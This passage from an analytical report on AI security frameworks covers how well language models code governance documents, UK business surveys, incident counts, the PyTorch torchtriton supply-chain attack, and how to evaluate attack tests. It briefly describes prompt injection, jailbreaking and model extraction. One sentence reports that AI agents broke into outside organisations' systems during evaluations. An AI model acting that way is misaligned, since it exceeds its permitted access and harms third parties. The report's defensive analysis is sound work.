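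Experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud and scams, but only 20% of the documents on that risk mention finance. Hung and colleagues rescale that rating from 5 to 1, and subtracting 0.20 leaves a gap of 0.80 (recalculated). To get one score for each sector, they square its 24 gaps, average them and take the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. Finance has the largest score. When they also take depth into account, finance and health care have the two largest.

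A sector with a large gap may still be protected. A bank has to follow general rules on security and risk whether or not it uses AI, and AGORA usually excludes such rules. The formula also produces positive gaps almost everywhere, since a sector that experts rated 5 has a gap of zero only if it appears in every document on the risk. Hung and colleagues therefore treat the scores as a relative ranking that suggests where to investigate further.

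### How reliable is the coding?

MIT offers little evidence that its model agrees with human reviewers. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, piloted the method on more than 950 documents. According to CSET's summary of the pilot, they chose a model by comparing five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. Neither that summary nor the paper by Hung and colleagues gives a figure for agreement. Six documents can be enough to identify a very poor model, but they are too few to estimate a model's error rate on 24 subdomains, some of which appear in only 1% or 2% of the federal documents.

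MIT may have changed the scale since then. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, learnbydoingwithsteven's newsletter summary of MIT's April 2026 update, reports that MIT replaced a five-point scale with the current three-point one and rewrote its instructions to make the model less overconfident. Both changes sound sensible, but if the summary is right, the pilot's reviewers didn't test the scale used for the newest results.

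Human annotators also disagree at times on this kind of work. Arnold and colleagues had two pairs of annotators apply AGORA's 77 tags to the same 21 documents. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.83 overall but ranged from 0.43 to 1 for individual tags. These figures are for AGORA's yes-or-no tags, not MIT's scores, and judging whether a measure is "comprehensive" seems harder than judging whether a subject comes up at all.

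The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that its model tends to overstate coverage by counting a risk as covered when a document contains governance-related language. It advises readers to treat the scores as broad patterns. A systematic validation study is still under way.

Research on similar tasks gives some idea of what such a study might find. In *ReCon*, Negi, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked eight small language models whether organisations' security policies met each of the 93 controls in ISO/IEC 27002, an international standard. They used three real sets of policies and treated certified auditors' verdicts as correct. The best model, Granite 4.1 8B, agreed with the auditors 80.65% of the time.

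That is less impressive than it sounds, because the auditors had found that the policies met the control in 169 of the 279 cases, so a program that always answered "conforms" would have agreed with them 61% of the time (recalculated). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does, was 0.528 for the best model. Balanced accuracy averages a model's success rates on policies that conform and policies that don't, so guessing scores about 50%. The best model scored 75%, and four of the eight scored below 60%.

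Many models in this test treated the text of the requirement, which was included in their instructions, as part of the policy. One reported that a policy mentioned data masking (hiding sensitive values in a dataset) when it didn't. In a coverage survey, this kind of error makes a gap look like coverage, which would skew the results in the same direction as the bias MIT reports. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is much more capable than these models and may well make the mistake less often, but only comparing its coding with that of humans on AGORA documents could show how much less.

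The models' confidence scores did not help identify errors. In the answers that Negi and colleagues examined, the scores varied with the verdict, at about 30 for "does not conform" and 90 or 95 for "conforms". A survey team that rechecked only the low-confidence answers would therefore review many of the reported gaps but miss the false claims of coverage.

Language models also seem to judge risk more leniently than people do. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) wrote 18 questions about a fictional supplier's security, with answers that were mostly reassuring but included some weaknesses. In one answer, the supplier described its software inventory as well established, but the inventory covered only about 85% of its software. Fifty professionals and five leading models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1,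 rated the risk in each answer from 0 to 10, and the models consistently gave lower ratings than the professionals.

The professionals could have been too cautious. The supplier was invented, so there was no real outcome to check the ratings against. Pinto and colleagues ran each model five times in separate conversations. Each model's ratings were stable across the runs but still differed from the human ones.

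### Tools that link risks to frameworks

The same technology can help an organisation check its own documents. Negi and colleagues' system cuts a policy into short overlapping passages, finds the five that seem most relevant to a control, and asks the model whether they satisfy it. It runs on an ordinary computer, so a company doesn't have to send confidential policies to an outside service. But the model uses only those passages, so if the search misses the paragraph on backups, it may report a gap that doesn't exist. When only the search method changed, the best model's agreement with the auditors ranged from 75.6% to 80.6%.

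IBM's Risk Atlas Nexus, an open-source toolkit, links entries in IBM's own list of risks to related entries in others, including MIT's taxonomy and NIST's Generative AI Profile. It can also use a language model to suggest which risks apply to a planned use of AI. This could save an analyst a lot of searching, but as in a hand-made crosswalk, a link doesn't prove coverage. The agreement figures from *ReCon* don't show that the suggested risks are reliable, because finding a control in a written policy is a different task from predicting what could go wrong with a new system.

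If the program quotes the passage behind each link, a reviewer can quickly reject false matches such as the data-masking claim. Missed provisions take longer to find, because someone has to read a sample of the documents where the program found nothing.

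## Evidence from surveys, incidents and attack tests

Even a good framework provision protects an AI system only if an organisation implements it and the resulting safeguard works against real attackers. Surveys give some idea of how many organisations use the frameworks and what security measures they take. Incident records and attack tests are better evidence of whether AI systems withstand attacks, though neither was designed to measure a framework's effect.

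### Which frameworks organisations use

The most recent international figures are in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Organisations most often named the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, as an influence on their responsible-AI practices in 2025 (60%), while 36% named the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and 33% named NIST's AI RMF. The figures come from a McKinsey survey of about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026, according to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026).

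A framework can count as an influence even if an organization uses little of it. A bank could name the AI RMF because its lawyers borrowed a definition from it for a policy, even if its engineers have never read MEASURE 2.7, the subcategory on evaluating security. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* makes a similar distinction between knowing about a framework and adopting it "in any meaningful governance sense".

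*Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) tested the AI RMF by having language models play staff at different levels of an organisation. The models could generally use the framework's language from their assigned roles, which suggests that the wording makes sense to people in different jobs. This is weak evidence about real organisations, because simulated staff don't face launch deadlines or managers who would prefer to skip the security review.

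The share of McKinsey's respondents reporting fewer AI incidents because of their organisations' responsible-AI policies was 8 percentage points higher than in 2024, according to *A view from DC* from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. But the organisations were judging their own policies, and there was no comparison group. AI incidents can also include biased decisions and false answers, so a company could have fewer incidents and be just as easy to attack.

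### AI-specific security in UK businesses

The UK government has asked businesses about AI security more directly. DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) was a telephone survey of businesses that used AI or planned to. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) asked a much broader sample a similar question in a new section.

| | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | January to February 2024 | August to December 2025 |
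| Businesses interviewed | 350 | 2,112 |
| Who the result covers | 239 businesses already using AI | Businesses using, adopting or actively considering AI (31% of the sample) |
| Has security practices for AI | 40% | 24% |
| Has none | 47% | 69% (38% plan to introduce them within a year, 31% have no plans) |
| Unsure | 13% | 7% (calculated from the other figures) |

The later figure of 24% includes businesses that were only considering AI and had little reason to protect systems they didn't yet have, so the fall from 40% doesn't show that security got worse. About 21% of all businesses had adopted AI tools. Even if every business with AI security practices was among those adopters, the share among users would be about 35% (calculated from the published percentages).

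DSIT warns that the findings from its 2024 sample don't represent UK businesses in general. It deliberately included more medium and large businesses than a representative sample would contain, chose sectors where it expected a lot of AI use or serious harm from an attack, and did not weight the results. Only 3% of the businesses called completed an interview.

In 2024, interviewers also asked businesses that had AI security practices, or intended to have them, what those practices were. The most common answer was "firewalls for AI" (27%), which could mean software that screens a chatbot's inputs or the company's ordinary network firewall. Another 19% mentioned keeping personal data from third parties, and 29% didn't know. Data poisoning, evasion and model theft do not appear in the published answers. People may have forgotten some safeguards in a 15-minute call, but the answers suggest that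 "AI-specific" security often meant ordinary security applied to a new product.

That may be enough for some businesses, such as a small firm that uses a purchased chatbot to draft letters and has no training data or model of its own to protect. But the firm still depends on the supplier's security, and few buyers seem to ask about it. When DSIT asked in 2024 which security features businesses expected AI companies to build in, 39% said there were none and 33% were unsure. A supplier could reasonably conclude that its customers don't care about security, while the customers assume that the supplier has dealt with it.

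Neither survey shows how many businesses use the AI RMF. In the 2024 sample, 14% followed "any" NIST standard, but NIST publishes many, including the much older Cybersecurity Framework. The AI RMF's share could be anywhere from zero to 14%.

Managers may also be unaware of some AI use. In late 2025, 45% of businesses told DSIT that AI was not relevant to them. Salahuddin and colleagues cite a 2025 UpGuard survey in which more than 80% of workers used AI tools that their employers hadn't approved, and 38% had shared confidential work data with an AI platform. UpGuard sells security products, so its figures warrant some caution. But if they are even roughly right, some businesses that consider AI irrelevant have staff who use it.

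Companies that sell AI security seem to know the official guidance much better than their customers do. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) reports on 50 such providers, surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 92% knew of the UK's AI code of practice, 86% knew of the European standard based on it, and half referred to these documents when creating or selling services. These providers could pass the code's advice on to businesses that have never read it. But taking part in the government study was voluntary, so providers that knew the government's code may have been more likely to respond.

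Customers still decide what to buy, and about half of the providers said some clients showed limited interest because they thought their existing security was sufficient or underestimated the risk of a breach. In DSIT's separate interviews for the breaches survey, a large travel business said the government "needs to establish a standard [AI] framework", although the government had already published its code. The business may have wanted binding rules or may not have known that the code existed.

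### What organisations do beyond compliance

Security teams often do more than a standard requires. Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022), in *Above and Beyond*, surveyed 40 US security professionals in government, education, health care, finance, consumer services and information technology. Thirty-seven said their organisations had added measures they believed compliance didn't require. Only 10 thought compliance programmes adequately protected them from most threats, while 23 disagreed and 7 were unsure. Of the 10, 7 still reported extra measures.

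The participants reported 300 extra measures in total, including many duplicates. The most common was multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password to log in (32 participants). Another 26 used software that monitors individual computers for suspicious activity. When asked which threats compliance missed, 12 participants mentioned sophisticated attacks, 10 mentioned emerging threats and 7 mentioned insiders.

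These results concern ordinary IT security, and mostly standards that the organisations had to follow. They come from a small group of volunteers, some of whom may have been wrong about what their standards required. Stevens and colleagues checked many of the measures and thought nearly all went beyond the relevant standards, but they couldn't obtain every standard and found some too vague to check.

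The study still weakens the assumption behind line-by-line audits, because few organisations seem to follow a document perfectly and do nothing else. Capable staff may fill many of the gaps an audit finds, but an organisation with no security staff probably won't fill them, and may not follow the document perfectly either.

Although they were not asked about breaches, 21 of the 40 participants said that earlier incidents had led their organisations to introduce new controls. These controls did not always address the weakness behind the incident, because some security teams also wanted to show management that they were doing something. One participant said that perfect security would make it harder to defend the security budget.

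This could leave AI systems poorly protected for longer than ordinary ones. A company quickly notices when ransomware locks its files and can then seek money for better security. But it may never find out that someone has extracted its model through normal-looking queries, so it may not fund the safeguard that the discovery would have prompted.

### What incident counts include

Vague provisions about attacks on AI matter more if such attacks are common. Huwyler sorted 133 cases into the nine domains of a threat taxonomy. The cases date from 30 May to 17 November 2025 and come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI.

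| Domain | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 81 | 61% |
| Unreliable outputs | 36 | 27% |
| Supply chain | 7 | 5% |
| Poisoning, privacy, adversarial attacks, bias, drift and intellectual property combined | 9 | 7% |

The last row is calculated by subtraction, and the apparent rarity of attacks on AI systems depends on how incidents are categorized. Huwyler files prompt injection under misuse, along with jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards), deepfakes, disinformation and employees' use of unapproved tools. The misuse count would therefore include both attacks on an AI system, such as a hidden instruction that makes an assistant forward private emails, and crimes against other people in which the AI works as the criminal intends, such as a deepfake of a chief executive.

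Huwyler doesn't publish a breakdown of the 81 misuse cases, so the number of attacks on AI systems can only be placed within a wide range. If none of the 81 was an attack on an AI system, and the nine cases in the last row were all bias or drift (a model's gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes), only the seven supply-chain cases would count, or 5% of the total. If all 81 and all nine were attacks, the count would be 97, or 73%. The true share is probably well below 73%, because deepfakes and disinformation are so common, but the published counts don't establish that.

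The paper's methods and results sections are also inconsistent. The methods section describes 133 incidents from 2019 to 2025 and gives unreliable outputs and bias as the most common failures, while the results section gives the much shorter period and puts misuse first. Huwyler reports no second coder, so it is unclear how often another person would have put the same case in a different domain. The percentages are best treated as a rough description of the database's contents.

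A public database also misses most incidents that stay private. Thousands of people may see a deepfake, and a journalist may write about it, but model extraction may leave only a pattern in a company's query logs, and a company that notices it has little reason to tell its competitors. Huwyler uses a similar argument to explain why the database has so few cases of bias and drift. The argument applies equally to poisoning and model theft, so Huwyler's conclusion that misuse and unreliable outputs dominate "operational reality" is too strong.

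In late 2025, 43% of businesses told DSIT that they had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, and 38% reported phishing. The official survey's breach types include malware, ransomware and unauthorised access to files, but there is no category for attacks on AI systems. A business whose chatbot had been tricked into revealing a customer's account might choose unauthorised access or "other", or might not think of it as a cyber breach.

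*Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* (ComplexDiscovery, 2026) reports that documented AI incidents rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. But more organisations were also using AI, and journalists may have paid more attention to incidents. Without a count of the systems in use, these totals can't show whether the average system became riskier.

Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during evaluations. In these incidents the AI system was the attacker, though it is usually assumed to be the target.

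### The false PyTorch package

A single well-documented attack can show more clearly which provisions would have helped. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes a late 2022 attack on developers who used PyTorch, a popular software framework for building AI models.

PyTorch relies on smaller packages that developers install with it. The project kept one of these, torchtriton, in its own index for "nightly" builds, the newest and least tested versions of the software. An attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the main public index for Python. The installer gave the public index priority by default, so developers trying to install PyTorch's package could receive the attacker's instead.

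The package collected usernames, network addresses, settings and files from the developer's computer and sent them to the attacker. Developers often store passwords and access keys in these settings. With the right key, an attacker could copy a model's weights or change its training data, although Smith and Ingram don't report that anyone did.

NIST released the AI RMF weeks later, so no victim could have been following it. ALTAI and the ICO toolkit already existed, as did NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue of ordinary security controls. The next table gives this report's own assessments for a hypothetical organisation that had all of today's documents and followed the provisions as written.

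| Provision or control | Likely effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| ALTAI, Requirement 2 | None. The three attacks it names don't include a compromised software package. |
| AI RMF, MAP 4.1 (risks of each component) | Might lead the team to list its packages and ask where they come from. |
| AI RMF, MANAGE 3.2 (monitoring pre-trained models) | None. The package was not a model. |
| AI RMF, MANAGE 2.4 (deactivating systems) | Little, if PyTorch appeared to work normally. |
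| Generative AI Profile, GV-6.1-009 (checking incident and vulnerability databases) | None until someone reported the package, but useful afterwards. |
| SP 800-53, SI-7 (integrity) | Could stop it, if the team compared the package with a trusted hash before installing it. |
| SP 800-53, AC-6 (least privilege) | Would limit the files and keys that the package could read. |
| SP 800-53, SC-7(10) (preventing exfiltration) | Could stop the stolen files from leaving the network. |

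The three most useful controls are all in SP 800-53, and none was written for AI. This supports NIST's decision to refer AI RMF readers to its security standards instead of repeating them. It also fits Smith and Ingram's view that conventional cyber attacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model, provided the attacker can get access.

But the controls would have taken some effort, because nightly builds change often and a team that checked hashes would have needed a new trusted hash for each version. Many teams would soon have given up. Keeping nightly builds off any computer that held important keys might have been easier, and MAP 4.1 could prompt that kind of decision if a team applied it carefully.

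One incident isn't enough to establish which attacks are most common. This one is well documented partly because it was an attack on ordinary software, so investigators could examine the malicious package to see what it did. The attack also hit the tools for building AI, so it is little evidence of how well provisions protect a model that customers are already using.

Smith and Ingram also describe a case in which a known safeguard didn't help because developers didn't use it. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The models exploited a file format that can carry hidden code. Developers introduced protections, but in early 2025 people were still finding malicious models that exploited the same weakness. Smith and Ingram attribute this partly to the limited choice of other formats and partly to developers' greater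 focus on model performance. The Cloud Security Alliance's control on saving and loading models safely addresses this weakness, but only in organisations that apply it.

### What attack tests can show

In an attack test, someone deliberately tries to break a system and records what happens. The result is more direct evidence than a survey answer, and the tester can collect it without waiting for a real attack.

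Ordinary security testing is fairly common. In the 2024 survey, a third of businesses told DSIT that in the previous year they had carried out penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break into a company's systems. Penetration testing is also one of the three services that AI security providers most often offer at every stage covered by the UK's AI code. However, DSIT's market study found that AI security services are less standardised than those for other software. For example, two hospitals could both say that testers had examined their diagnostic models, even if one team had checked the login page and the other had tried to make the model miss tumours.

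The strength of a test depends heavily on the attacks the testers choose. A defence tested only against old attacks may get an excellent result and still fail against a determined attacker. A better test gives skilled people time to study the defence and design attacks for it. Inviting many outsiders to try can also help, because they are less likely to share the designers' assumptions.

Tests can also overstate risk. Smith and Ingram point out that academic attacks often ignore practical conditions and may fail in the real world. For example, a researcher with a complete copy of a bank's fraud detector could calculate exactly how to disguise a stolen payment, but a criminal who sees only "approved" or "declined", and whose card is blocked after three attempts, would find this much harder. The test result is useful to the bank only if the testers explain what access they had.

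The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an AI assistant resists 99% of attempted prompt injections, an attacker who sends 100 of them by email has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and one who sends 300 has about a 95% chance. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real ones aren't. An attacker who learns from failures can do better, and a company that blocks suspicious senders can make the attacker do worse. A 99% block rate means very little unless the company also knows how many attempts an attacker can make and how much damage one success would do.

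An organisation can meet MEASURE 2.7 whatever its tests find. Two suppliers could therefore give a hospital equally thorough reports, even if one model withstood a month of skilled attacks and the other failed on the first morning. If the hospital asks only whether each supplier tests its models in line with the AI RMF, both can truthfully answer yes. The hospital would learn far more by asking who attacked the model, how long they had and what they managed to do.

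Documenting a failed test still has some value. Three participants in *Above and Beyond* said their organisations were more likely to go beyond compliance after a penetration test. A written report also makes it harder for managers to claim that nobody knew of the problem. "Test and document" can therefore improve security, but only if someone with a budget acts on the report.

### Comparing organisations that follow a framework with those that don't

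None of the surveys described here compares how well AI systems resist attack in organisations that follow a framework and in similar organisations that don't. Such a comparison would be difficult, because even a large difference between the two groups could have causes other than the framework.

Organisations that are careful about AI security tend to be careful about other security too. In the 2024 survey, 87% of businesses with AI-specific practices had a formal cyber security policy, compared with 72% of all the businesses interviewed. If businesses with AI-specific practices suffered fewer attacks on their AI, the reason could be their general security, larger budgets or better staff, with no contribution from the framework.

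The opposite mistake is also possible. Many organisations add controls after an incident, so a researcher who surveyed them only once might find that those with the most controls had suffered the most attacks, and wrongly conclude that the controls didn't work.

Reported breaches are also a poor measure of success because a framework that helps a company detect attacks it used to miss can increase its number of reported incidents even as its security improves. In late 2025, 69% of large businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous year, compared with 42% of businesses with fewer than ten employees. Large businesses generally have more security measures, but they may also be more attractive targets and, as DSIT suggests, better at noticing attacks.

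Even the two groups are hard to define. The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies basic security in five areas. In the same survey, 24% of businesses said they had technical controls in all five, but only 5% said they adhered to the scheme. A study comparing certified businesses with all others would count many well-protected businesses as unprotected, and so underestimate the scheme's effectiveness. The same could happen in a study of the AI RMF, because a company can test its models thoroughly without knowing about MEASURE 2.7.

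A randomised trial would avoid many of these problems. Researchers could recruit organisations that wanted help with a framework, test their AI systems, and then randomly choose half to get the help immediately and half to get it a year later. Random assignment should make the two groups similar at the start in budget, skill and past incidents. The delay would not deny anyone essential protection, since the frameworks are voluntary and every participant could still improve its security in other ways.

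Researchers would need to record which provisions each organisation carried out, and from which edition of the framework. Otherwise, a company that appointed a committee and one that retrained its model with better data checks would both count as "users of the AI RMF". They should also measure the quality of governance separately from resistance to attack, a distinction that *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* draws. Following a framework might make responsibilities at a hospital much clearer without making its diagnostic model any harder to fool.

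At the end of the year, an independent team would attack every system with the same amount of time and access, without knowing which group it belonged to. Using test results instead of real incidents would also make the trial much smaller. Suppose the team could break 60% of systems in the waiting group and 45% in the group that had received help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 170 systems in each group. If they waited for real breaches, and help reduced the yearly rate from 4% to 3%, they would need about 5,300 in each group. (All four rates are invented, and the sample sizes come from the standard formula for comparing two proportions.)

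Recruiting 340 organisations and attacking all their systems would still be expensive. A cheaper first step would be to test a few dozen systems before and after their owners adopt a framework. Without a waiting group, the researchers couldn't rule out other causes of any improvement. But if the testers broke in just as easily the second time, the owners would have good reason to doubt that the framework had made their systems harder to attack.
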